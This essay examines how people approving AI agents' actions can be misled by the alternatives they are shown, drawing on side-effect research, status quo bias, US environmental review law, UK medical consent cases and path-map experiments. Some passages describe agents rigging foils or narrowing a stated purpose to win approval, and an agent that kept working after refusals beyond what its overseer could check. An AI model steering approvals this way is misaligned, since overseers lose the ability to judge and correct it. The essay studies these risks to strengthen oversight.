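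An overseer may not be able to tell what a command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts show a raw command on one line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. An overseer who doesn't know what an action would do can't compare it with any alternative, including taking no action.

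Reviewing plans isn't a complete substitute, though. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the foil. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same commands equally often and randomly vary whether the prompt mentions an alternative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests offering the overseer several options for consequential actions, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. I expect this to help in cases like the server example, where the overseer doesn't know the best option. But Shi and colleagues found that people often overlooked the right answer on an AI's list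 of candidates, so naming a good alternative may not be enough.

### Three meanings of "nothing"

Before the agent starts work, "nothing" has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the database stays where it is. Once the agent is halfway through a task, "nothing" can mean several things, and researchers who study side effects have had to choose between them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train agents to do a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their agents learn from rewards, so they subtracted a penalty for changing the world:

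total reward = *r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, and *b* is a baseline state. The function *d* measures how far *s* departs from *b*, and *β* sets how much that counts. The formula can't be used until somebody chooses the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
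- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. For an action that the agent is only proposing, this means stopping now.

Suppose our server agent has taken the database offline and copied part of it when the new disk turns out to be much slower than expected. Finishing the move would keep customers out until the next afternoon and cost $45,000 in total. The agent asks for permission to continue. The table gives invented costs in thousands of dollars, counted from the start of the evening.

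| Meaning of "nothing" | Cost of "nothing" | Cost of finishing | Result of finishing | How finishing looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state: database online, no orders lost | 0 | 45 | 45 lost | Terrible |
| Agent never acted: database left on the worn-out disk | 40 | 45 | 5 lost | Slightly harmful |
| Agent stops now: database offline until somebody repairs it the next evening | 90 | 45 | 45 saved | Excellent |

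The right baseline depends on what the overseer wants to know. If she is deciding what to do next, she should use the present state, because she can't recover the orders already lost. If she is deciding whether to trust the agent with another move, she should compare the outcome with what would have happened if it had not acted. A comparison with the starting state shows what has changed since the evening began, but it leaves out the risk that the old disk would have failed anyway.

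She might easily approve the command because stopping now would be so much worse, and conclude that the agent has done well. But stopping is so expensive only because the agent took the database offline. She would also miss a better option that none of the three baselines includes. The old disk still holds all the data, so the agent could bring the database back online there and copy it live. The live copy would cost $3,000, bringing the total to $9,000 with the $6,000 of orders already lost.

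Krakovna and colleagues used small simulated worlds to show what behaviour each baseline encourages. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three measures of change led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. A server agent trained this way might try to stop customers from closing their accounts.

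In another world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Stepwise inaction avoided both problems in these tests. It requires looking ahead, because an agent that puts a vase on the belt does no visible damage until the vase reaches the end. It also has a weakness when work is half-finished. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means crashing, and spilling coffee in the car doesn't register as harm compared with a crash. Similarly, once the server agent has taken a database offline, almost anything it does next will look better than stopping.

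Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing literal inaction with a sensible default, such as following the road, but they note that this is hard to define for tasks in general. For the database, the default could be going back to the old disk and leaving the data there. That would cost $46,000, which is the $6,000 already lost plus the $40,000 expected cost of leaving the database where it was. Finishing the move would then save only $1,000, compared with the $45,000 in the table. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and leave no safe state to return to.

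The wording of a refusal can also change the foil. In Claude Code, a plain "No" in the main conversation stops the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the overseer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. The alternative to the command is then whatever the agent tries next, which the overseer may not learn until later.

One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits set by those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "don't read my password file" is narrower than "don't do anything that needs my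 password".

### Should doing nothing be the default foil?

Comparing an action with doing nothing takes little effort, because the agent doesn't have to search for alternatives and the overseer doesn't have to know any. The comparison is also always available, since any proposed action can be left undone. Laws on environmental review also require officials to consider taking no action, but alongside other alternatives.

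A no-action foil is harder to rig than one the agent selects, because an agent that wants approval can't use an obviously worse plan as a decoy. If an action is worse than doing nothing, it also can't be the best one available, so the overseer can refuse it without looking further. This is particularly useful for commands such as file deletions, where the main question is often whether to run them at all.

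But the agent can still influence the consequences of taking no action. Once it had taken the database offline, stopping would leave it down, so every later command looked better by comparison. An agent could do this without intending to manipulate the overseer. She can protect herself by reviewing the plan before work begins and asking how the agent would get back to a safe state if she stopped it halfway. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that oversight requires real alternatives, including the ability to change a plan, pause the work and restore a safe state.

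The more serious objection is that beating a bad status quo is weak evidence that a plan is good. Leaving the database on its worn-out disk has an expected cost of $40,000, so a move that cost $39,000 would pass the test, even though a live copy would cost $3,000. If the disk were in worse condition, even more wasteful plans would pass. Economists have derived a similar result in formal models of advice.

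The no-action foil also hides better actions, such as live copying. The overseer wouldn't find them by reading each prompt more carefully, because the prompt doesn't include them.

"Not this action" can also mean a different plan. When someone asked Krarup and colleagues' planning system why a step was in the plan, it removed the step and looked for a plan without it. A coding agent could do something similar by adding a line to its prompt: "If you refuse, I will copy the database live instead, which should take an hour longer." The overseer would then know what would happen if she refused, and could judge that alternative. But the agent would be choosing the foil, so it could offer a poor one.

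### People's bias towards the status quo

Even with accurate numbers, an overseer may not weigh an action and the status quo evenly. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed this bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one experiment, people imagined inheriting a large sum of money and chose among several investments. They were more likely to choose an investment if they had been told that much of the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real health insurance choices at Harvard University, where new employees were more likely than existing ones to choose recently introduced plans.

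Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. The psychologists Ritov and Baron separated the two in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992) by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted. They found that people mainly preferred not to act, even when that meant letting the situation change.

Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its commands, although either bias would seem to lead overseers to refuse too many. One possible reason is that "yes" and "no" both take a single keystroke, so neither counts as doing nothing. Another is that an overseer who has already given the agent a task may see its work as the status quo, so that refusing a command feels like an interruption and approving it feels like leaving things alone. Both ideas are conjecture and can't be tested with the approval figures.

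The bias may matter more when the overseer is deciding whether the work should start. Someone used to the old disk might turn down even an easy live copy, while the comparison with a failing disk makes a disruptive offline move look good. These errors push in opposite directions, but we shouldn't assume they cancel out. She can check for the bias by asking whether, if the database were already on the new disk, she would go to any trouble to move it back to the worn-out one. If not, her reluctance to move it probably comes from the risk and disruption of the move, or from habit, and the agent can only help her with the risk and disruption.

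## Laws that make experts name alternatives: environmental review and medical consent

A coding agent asking for permission doesn't have to mention a better option. Environmental review law in the United States and medical consent law in the United Kingdom do require experts to name alternatives. Both have rules for who names the alternatives when the person proposing something knows more about it than the person judging it.

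### Who names the alternatives to a dam or a bridge

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The original law required agencies to cover "alternatives to the proposed action" but didn't specify how many or which ones.

Congress rewrote that clause in June 2023. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires "a reasonable range of alternatives". Each one has to be feasible, both technically and economically, and has to serve the proposal's stated purpose. The agency must also analyze any negative environmental impacts of a no-action alternative.

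This splits the choice of foils three ways. The statute sets one foil, no action. The agency picks most of the others, because it writes the statement of purpose they must meet. The public can suggest more, because another part of the law, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 55*, requires an agency starting an impact statement to ask for comments on alternatives.

The replacement of the Woodrow Wilson Bridge near Washington, D.C., involved all three. According to the court opinion published by FindLaw, the planners considered more than 350 proposals from individuals and organizations. The final statement examined eight alternatives in detail, including building nothing. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the highway agency left out ten-lane designs because it had decided that they would not do enough to relieve traffic congestion, which was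 the purpose of the project. Opponents sued over this, and the appeals court sided with the agency. The agency's purpose therefore determined which of the public's foils got a full comparison.

### A purpose that only one plan can meet

An agency can abuse this power by defining a project's purpose to fit the plan it already favors. That was the issue in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a decision by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a proposed dam in southern Illinois. The city of Marion had too little water, and of poor quality, and a neighboring water district also needed a new supply. Marion asked the Corps for permission to dam a creek and make a lake that would serve both.

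Munson's summary for law students, *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, recounts that the Corps and the city defined the purpose as supplying both users from a single source. That definition ruled out giving each user its own source, however cheap or harmless that might have been. The court held that the Corps had broken the law. LexPlug's *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* gives the rule that an agency can't define the purpose so narrowly that it excludes reasonable alternatives, and can't just adopt the applicant's self-serving definition.

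An AI agent could make the same move. Here are three ways the server agent might describe its purpose:

| Stated purpose | Alternatives that meet it |
|---|---|
| Run the tested offline move tonight | None |
| Get the database off the worn-out disk tonight | Copying it live |
| Protect customer records at the lowest expected cost | Copying it live, waiting until Sunday, and perhaps others |

All three sound sensible, and the agent could report honestly on every alternative that met the purpose it had chosen. But the overseer doesn't need technical knowledge to challenge that purpose. Even if she has never heard of live copying, she can ask why the purpose has to include an outage. She would do well to check the purpose before she looks at the list of alternatives.

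### The burden on objectors

If an agency leaves out a good alternative, people can usually challenge the omission only if someone raised that alternative at the time. The leading case is *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. In part of the case, opponents of a planned nuclear plant in Michigan argued that the regulator should have given more thought to energy conservation, which might have made the plant unnecessary.

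The Supreme Court ruled for the regulator. It held that an impact statement isn't defective merely because it omits some "alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". It also expected objectors to explain their alternative well enough to give the agency a reason to investigate, rather than hint at it and then complain in court that the agency had ignored it.

This is a practical answer to Lipton's worry that the question "why this rather than anything else?" is too open-ended. The First Circuit (1979) quoted the Supreme Court's remark a year later, in a dispute over how many other sites the regulator should have compared with Seabrook, the proposed site of another nuclear plant. The First Circuit observed that no single rule settles how many alternatives to study, or what kind.

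Challengers who don't meet this burden can lose. *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004; official summary reprinted in ELR 2011) concerned safety rules for Mexican trucks entering the United States. The agency had written an environmental assessment, a shorter study used to decide whether a full impact statement is necessary. Opponents told the Supreme Court that the assessment didn't discuss alternatives adequately. The court held that they had forfeited this objection because they hadn't proposed their alternatives when the agency asked for comments.

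The court did leave some room for people who say nothing, because the agency has the primary responsibility for obeying the law and a flaw may be so obvious that nobody needs to point it out. If every competent administrator would think of live copying, a similar exception might apply to an agent that left it out, even if the overseer never mentioned it. The exception would help an overseer less if their best option was unusual.

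In practice, the rule's burden falls on the public as a whole, so it is less hard than it looks on people who don't know the alternatives. One informed person can meet it for everybody. A resident who knows nothing about water engineering benefits if an environmental group hires an engineer who does. Other federal agencies with relevant expertise must also have a chance to comment. An overseer looking at a permission prompt normally has no such help.

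### Agencies have had more discretion since 2025

Courts now give agencies more leeway. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that a lower court had not shown enough deference to the regulator of a planned railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court also ruled that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as those upstream and downstream of the railway.

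The dispute was about environmental effects, but the opinion also mentions alternatives. According to a passage quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*, judges should not micromanage an agency's choices about effects and "feasible alternatives" if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A purpose as narrow as the one in *Simmons* might still fall outside that zone, but less blatant cases have probably become harder to win.

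The White House's Council on Environmental Quality has also withdrawn its detailed regulations, which had applied to all federal agencies since 1978 and required them to consider the option of taking no action. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a 2024 appeals court decision that the council had no authority to make binding rules, and to an executive order from President Trump in January 2025. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made it final in January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury says that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

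The statute still requires agencies to study alternatives. However, the 2023 text presupposes a no-action alternative more than it requires one, so even that foil now depends more on each agency's procedures.

*Vermont Yankee* described the law's demands on agencies as essentially procedural. Even an agency that has listed every alternative and compared them properly may go ahead with a plan that is more harmful than another on the list. The law makes sure other people can see the comparison and leaves it to them to object.

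### The patient who didn't ask the right question

Medical consent has no public comment period, and for a long time British law relied partly on patients to ask questions. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court explained why that didn't work.

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and in a vaginal birth they had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. This emergency can injure the mother. It also carried a risk of about 1 in 500 of damaging the nerves of the baby's arm, and a smaller risk of depriving the baby of oxygen.

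Montgomery told her doctor more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The doctor didn't mention shoulder dystocia or discuss a planned cesarean section as an alternative. She thought the risk of serious harm was very small and that, if she raised it, nearly every diabetic patient would ask for a cesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. She would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically, and would have arranged a cesarean if Montgomery had requested one. During the birth, the baby's shoulders got stuck and he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy.

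Montgomery must have known that cesareans existed, since the doctor had told her she would have one if labor ran into difficulties. She was also a science graduate whose mother and sister were family doctors. But she didn't know the fact that made a planned cesarean a serious alternative. An overseer may lack this kind of fact more often than she is unaware that the best option exists. For instance, she may know that live copying exists but not that it would avoid tonight's outage.

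The lower courts ruled against Montgomery, partly because she had expressed a general worry instead of asking about specific risks. The Supreme Court called this approach "profoundly unsatisfactory", for three reasons:

1. The patients who most need information are the least able to ask for it. The more a patient already knows, the easier it is for her to ask the question that obliges her doctor to answer.
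2. Judges end up drawing very fine lines between a question and an expression of concern.
3. Most patients feel at least a little intimidated by doctors, and appointments are short.

The first reason is the clearest legal statement of the problem with making the overseer supply the foil. Under the old approach, Montgomery's doctor would have had to answer honestly if she had asked "why not a cesarean?", but she had no particular reason to ask.

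The court therefore made it the doctor's duty to take reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of the material risks of the recommended treatment "and of any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. In an Australian case that the court discussed, an operation risked blinding a patient in one eye. She was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

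There are exceptions for emergencies, for patients who would rather not know, and for information that would seriously damage the patient's health. But a doctor can't use the last exception to prevent a choice she disagrees with. She may argue for the treatment she prefers if the patient knows the case for and against each option. She must also explain things in terms the patient can understand. The court warned against "bombarding" the patient with technical information or treating a signature on a form as proof of consent. An agent that mentioned live copying only in a 40-page appendix would fail this test.

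### From ten treatments to four

*Montgomery* left open who decides whether an alternative is "reasonable". In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave that decision to the medical profession.

Neil McCulloch, who was 39, went into hospital twice in 2012 with chest pains. His doctors suspected pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. The cardiologist did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because the diagnosis was uncertain and McCulloch had no pain when she saw him. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should at least have told him the drugs were an option. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether the drugs were appropriate.

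The court ruled for the hospital because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the cardiologist's view that the drugs were not a reasonable alternative. Under the test the court applied, it did not matter that other responsible doctors would have prescribed them.

The judges illustrated the rule with an imaginary patient who has ten possible treatments. Her doctor decides that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees. The doctor must tell her about the recommended treatment and the other three, with their benefits, drawbacks and material risks. The doctor must also mention the option of no treatment, if that is reasonable, but need not mention the six remaining treatments.

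The treatments a patient hears about depend on her doctor. If the treatments in the example are numbered 1 to 10, this doctor might keep 1, 2, 3 and 4, while a colleague who also has respectable support keeps 4, 5, 6 and 7. Neither is negligent, although their lists share only treatment 4. A patient who would have preferred treatment 6 would hear about it from the colleague but not from her own doctor. If doctors had to disclose every option that either doctor's supporters considered reasonable, both doctors' patients would hear about seven treatments.

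The family's lawyer proposed something close to this. Judges would decide which alternatives were reasonable, and would take into account what mattered to the patient and what other doctors thought. Otherwise, he argued, the doctor has the information and it may never reach the patient. The court rejected this even for cases in which the doctor knows that some of her colleagues disagree with her. It gave several reasons:

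- A doctor might have to offer a treatment that she considered wrong for the patient, such as a drug that is normally safe but dangerous in combination with one the patient already takes.
- Long lists can make it harder to choose well.
- Doctors couldn't predict what a judge would later call reasonable, so they might protect themselves by listing everything.

Overload is a real problem and a reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't settle who should write the list. A doctor could also name the other six treatments in a sentence and say why she ruled them out. That would take little time, though it might worry some patients or tempt them towards a bad option.

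Some legal scholars object to the ruling in *McCulloch*. *Disappointingly clinical*, a journal article on the case, argues that the ruling is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of its progress. The critics have some support in the text of *Montgomery*, which rejected the idea that whether to discuss an alternative treatment is purely a matter of professional judgment. The judges in *McCulloch* replied that a doctor first uses professional judgment to work out the reasonable options, and only then has a duty to discuss them.

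Under the ruling, a doctor who has listed the reasonable treatments must still normally disclose all of them, not only the ones she prefers. In rare cases, a court can also reject medical opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

Under *McCulloch*, whether the server agent had to mention live copying would depend on why it left that option out. If good database administrators would also have ruled it out for lack of a tested script, the agent would not have to mention it. If they would all have considered it reasonable and the agent just preferred the offline move, it would have to tell the overseer about live copying.

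### Protection for someone who can't name the alternative

| | Environmental review | Medical consent |
|---|---|---|
| Foil named in the rule | No action | No treatment, if that is reasonable |
| How the expert narrows the list | Feasibility and the purpose of the project | Clinical judgment |
| Who else can add a foil | Anyone who comments | The patient, or another doctor she consults |
| If no outsider names an alternative | A later challenge will usually fail | The doctor must still disclose the reasonable ones |
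| How courts check the list | It must fall within a broad zone of reasonableness | A responsible body of medical opinion must support it |

Medical consent law offers better protection than environmental review to a layperson who is alone with the expert. The patient is entitled to hear about the reasonable alternatives without having to know or ask anything. In environmental review, the agency must also produce some alternatives unprompted, but someone who wants to challenge a missing one generally needs to have raised it, or to know that somebody else did.

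Environmental review may do better than medical consent when experts disagree, because its process is public. An engineer who thinks the agency has overlooked something can say so before the decision. After *McCulloch*, a patient may never learn that other doctors would have offered her something else. She can get a second opinion, but she has to suspect that she needs one.

Neither system fully prevents experts from filtering out alternatives. In environmental review, a narrow purpose can exclude an option that everyone agrees would work, as in *Simmons*, while in medical consent, clinical judgment mostly excludes options whose value is in dispute. Either filter could exclude live copying. An overseer could borrow from both systems by writing the purpose herself, requiring the agent to disclose every reasonable option that meets it, and having someone else look for omissions when the stakes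 justify it.

### What stands behind the experts

Copying these rules into an agent's instructions would not reproduce the institutions that make them work. Under *McCulloch*, doctors decide which alternatives to list because their list can be checked against the views of their profession. The General Medical Council, which has regulated British doctors since 1858, publishes guidance on consent, and both it and the doctors' professional association made arguments to the court. "A responsible body of medical opinion" consists of doctors who can give evidence and disagree with one another.

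AI agents have no such body of opinion. Several copies of one model might all rate live copying as reasonable, but they would probably miss the same problems. A better standard for the server agent would be what competent human administrators consider reasonable. That standard is harder to apply where agents do work that no human profession has done.

Liability also works differently for an AI agent. Montgomery sued the health board that employed her doctor and won damages for her son. An agent has no license to lose and no money to pay damages. The company that built or deployed it may be liable, which gives the company a reason to make its agents disclose alternatives. But this affects the agent only through its training and instructions, and only if somebody discovers that an alternative was left out.

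Courts help most with discovery. The judges in *Montgomery* relied heavily on the doctor's own testimony that any diabetic patient who knew the risk would have asked for a cesarean. Other doctors testified about whether the doctor's silence was acceptable. An overseer can ask her agent why it didn't mention an option, but Hao and colleagues' results suggest she may not get the real reason.

Courts are also slow. The Supreme Court decided *Montgomery* more than 15 years after the birth, and the bridge planners had time to consider hundreds of proposals. That pace may be tolerable for a dam, or for a rule that will govern millions of later consultations. An agent that takes hundreds of actions a day would need a much faster check, and most of its omissions would do too little harm for anyone to sue.

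## A data-analysis agent that shows the paths it did not take

A teacher planning a school trip asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. She gives the ages because she expects children's tickets to be cheaper. When the agent finds a price, she reviews its steps, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits her budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, she has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the pupils lived in the state.

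*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how an overseer can check an agent's work carefully and still miss a mistake. The price was correct for pupils who lived in the state. To catch the mistake, the teacher would have had to ask "why the resident price rather than the non-resident one?", but she didn't know that the aquarium charged non-residents a different price. The agent didn't know where the pupils lived. A more capable agent could have made the same mistake, because the missing fact was about her class.

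The agent could have stopped to ask the teacher, but a complex task involves many such assumptions, and few people want to be asked about each one. It could also have guessed from what it knew about her, as the exercise adviser guessed its users' choices, but no model of a user includes everything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose letting the agent finish and then showing the user a map of the choices it made, the alternatives to each, and the results those alternatives would have produced. If the teacher had seen the resident and non-resident prices side by side before she approved the purchase, she would have known which one she needed.

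A complete map quickly becomes too big to read, since five choices with three options each make 3⁵ = 243 paths. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested whether a map helps and whether a small one works as well as a larger one.

### One analysis or several

The test used data analysis, where one question can have many defensible answers. An analyst must decide which outliers to drop, which factors to control for and which statistical model to use, and a different choice can reverse the result.

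The participants were 48 people who knew some statistics but not enough to work out a full set of alternative analyses themselves. They considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible. Some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

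Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and a map for the other. The procedure was the same both times:

1. The participant stated a belief about the answer, as a best guess and a range of plausible alternatives.
2. The participant reviewed the results, which the researchers described as AI-generated. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine. The map showed either all nine or just the lowest, the median and the highest, with a grid of the choices behind each.
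3. With the results hidden, the participant stated a belief again.
4. The participant rated the mental effort involved and said what they would do next.

### How much weight people gave to extreme results

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured overreliance by how far an extreme result moved people's beliefs. They used a standard formula called the Weight of Advice:

Weight of Advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

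The weight ranges from 0, if someone ignored the result, to 1, if they adopted it completely. Suppose the overseer in the server example thinks the old disk has a 10% chance of failing before Sunday. The agent's analysis gives a 30% chance, and she raises her estimate to 25%. The weight is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.75.

People gave extreme results 0.28 less weight when they saw a map. If the overseer's weight had dropped by the same amount, from 0.75 to 0.47, the overseer would have ended up at about 19%.

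| Measure | Change with a map | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result (standard deviations) | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Time spent on the results (seconds) | +138 | +103 to +173 |
| Effort due to the difficulty of the material (9-point scale) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Effort due to the way it was presented (9-point scale) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
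| Effort that went into learning (9-point scale) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

The comparison favors the map somewhat, because the single analysis always had an extreme result. An agent that ran one analysis might happen to get a result near the median, which would leave less for a map to correct. The researchers chose extreme results deliberately, to test whether people anchor on a single defensible answer at all. They also departed from their registered plan by removing weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, after finding large outliers.

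These questions have no agreed answer, so the median can't be taken as the right one. The experiment shows that a map kept people from being swayed by one analysis, not that it brought them closer to the truth. Although the nine analyses disagreed even about the direction of the effect, people who saw a map changed their best guess more readily than their confidence in it, and the range of answers they considered plausible was hardly any wider.

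An extra 138 seconds is reasonable for one important analysis, but for an agent that takes 100 actions a day, the extra time would total nearly four hours.

Showing nine paths was not clearly better than showing three. It lowered the Weight of Advice by a further 0.08 (interval −0.25 to +0.10), and people reported putting slightly less effort into learning. This gives some support for keeping maps short, but the three-path map showed the lowest, median and highest results, which the researchers could pick only because they already had all nine. An agent that stopped after its first three analyses might show three that happened to agree.

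About two-thirds of participants preferred the map. Five took the median as their answer, and four looked for the one correct analysis. One chose the analysis closest to their own beliefs, which is a risk of showing people several defensible results. Two others worried about *p*-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports one with the desired result.

### What people would have tried next

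Overseers need a map if they can't think of the alternatives themselves. Someone looking at a single analysis has to think of controlling for age before they can ask, "Why didn't you control for age?" When participants said what they would do next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative. Four suggested another factor to control for, and two suggested another model. Ten more said in general terms that they would change the model or the factors, and one of them admitted to being "kind of rusty" at coming up with suitable methods. The remaining 32 suggested neither.

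The question was open-ended, so some people may have had an alternative in mind and mentioned something else. But everyone answered it twice, once after seeing a map, so they had all seen that an analyst could choose differently.

This is a problem whenever the overseer has to name the foil. Someone who says "try a different model" knows there are alternatives but leaves the agent to choose one. Similarly, half of the contrastive questions about plans in Krarup and colleagues' study were only about why a step was there, without specifying an alternative.

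### How few good options people think of

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes experiments on how people come up with options. Students at the University of Oklahoma, where parking was scarce, imagined that they represented the student body on the parking committee and wrote down every solution they could think of, with no time limit. The researchers combined the ideas into one list, and other people rated their quality.

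The average student came up with 11.2 ideas, about 2.5 of them good enough to be serious candidates. The combined list had 25 that good. Nearly two-thirds of students suggested a multistory parking garage, which the student newspaper had been covering at the time. Only 7% suggested the highest-rated idea, improving the campus trolley and bus service. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published a journal article on this line of research, *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

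Comparing one person with a whole group is a demanding standard. Missing the best option also does little harm if the next best is nearly as good, and the parking garage had the second-highest rating, 77.5 against 100 for better trolleys and buses. But an overseer can't count on the next best option being that close. In the server example, the best option she knows costs four times as much as the live copy.

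Motivation doesn't seem to explain the results. In a follow-up, one group could earn up to a dollar for each good idea and another earned 50 cents for each idea of any kind. People in both groups still produced only two or three good ideas each. When the researchers asked how many good ideas were still missing, the typical guess was about three, although the true number was over 20. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which people can have without noticing. He proposed that people judge how many options are left by searching their memory, and the same search has just failed to find those options.

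This affects when an overseer will ask for help. If she thinks she is missing three good options, she may go ahead with what she has, even though she would presumably ask the agent to list some if she knew she was missing 20.

Some people are much better at thinking of alternatives. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good students. They averaged 26 different ideas each, compared with 12 for the undergraduates in an earlier experiment. The graduate students knew this subject well, but they also beat undergraduates on a problem where their expertise should not have helped. They scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for many different uses of an ordinary object. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that this ability accounted for much of the difference,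 and that the effect of expertise was still unsettled. A company might therefore benefit from choosing overseers partly for their ability to think of alternatives.

Extra time helped less. The graduate students had about a week between sessions to think of more ideas, and added an average of 2.3 each.

### Why one alternative may not lead to others

An overseer who sees the agent's decision first may also find it harder to think of something different. Gettys describes an experiment in which people had to guess what a place was from three clues: most visitors stayed only a short time, it had unusual smells, and it was open only during business hours. People who were first told it might be a bakery tended to suggest other pleasant places, such as a restaurant or a flower shop, while those told it might be a dump were more likely to suggest places like a chemical plant or a public restroom.

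In a second study, the researchers asked people for a place that fitted the clues "for another reason". Among those who thought of one, the bias almost disappeared. They were looking for explanations rather than actions, but an overseer could try something similar. An offline move tonight may lead her to think of offline moves at other times, but she could instead ask herself how to protect the records in a completely different way.

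The agent could help by describing a type of alternative rather than a specific one. In another of Gettys's experiments, people who heard a general strategy could usually turn it into specific actions, but people who heard one specific action rarely worked out the strategy behind it. "We could move the database without an outage" might therefore prompt more ideas than "we could wait until Sunday".

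### What people notice when branches are missing

An overseer who has seen a map still has to judge whether it is complete. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978, which suggests that people are bad at this. It used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start.

One group of students saw a tree with six main causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the main causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

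Anyone who noticed the missing causes should have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". The table shows how much of that share people moved. The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Causes removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
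| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students mostly gave the missing share to the causes they could see. In the first group, for example, the share for battery problems rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Slovic and colleagues call this "out of sight, out of mind" and say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students.

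The mechanics did rather better by another measure. Students who saw the full tree put "all other problems" at 7.8%, so those who saw the first pruned tree should have added 39 percentage points to that figure but added about 6. Mechanics should have added 38 points but added about 16. Knowing the subject helped, but even the mechanics missed more than half of what had been removed from the tree.

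In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it was less common overall for cars to fail to start. A map of an agent's options that leaves out a risk might similarly make the whole decision look safer.

These results suggest that a path map could replace one kind of overreliance with another. An overseer who sees only the offline move may trust it too much. If she sees a map that also includes the options of waiting until Sunday and leaving the database alone, she may trust the map too much because it looks complete. Adding a line that says "other options may exist" probably wouldn't help much, since the students had both a warning and a branch for everything else. It would be more useful to state how the agent looked for alternatives and which kinds it didn't consider.

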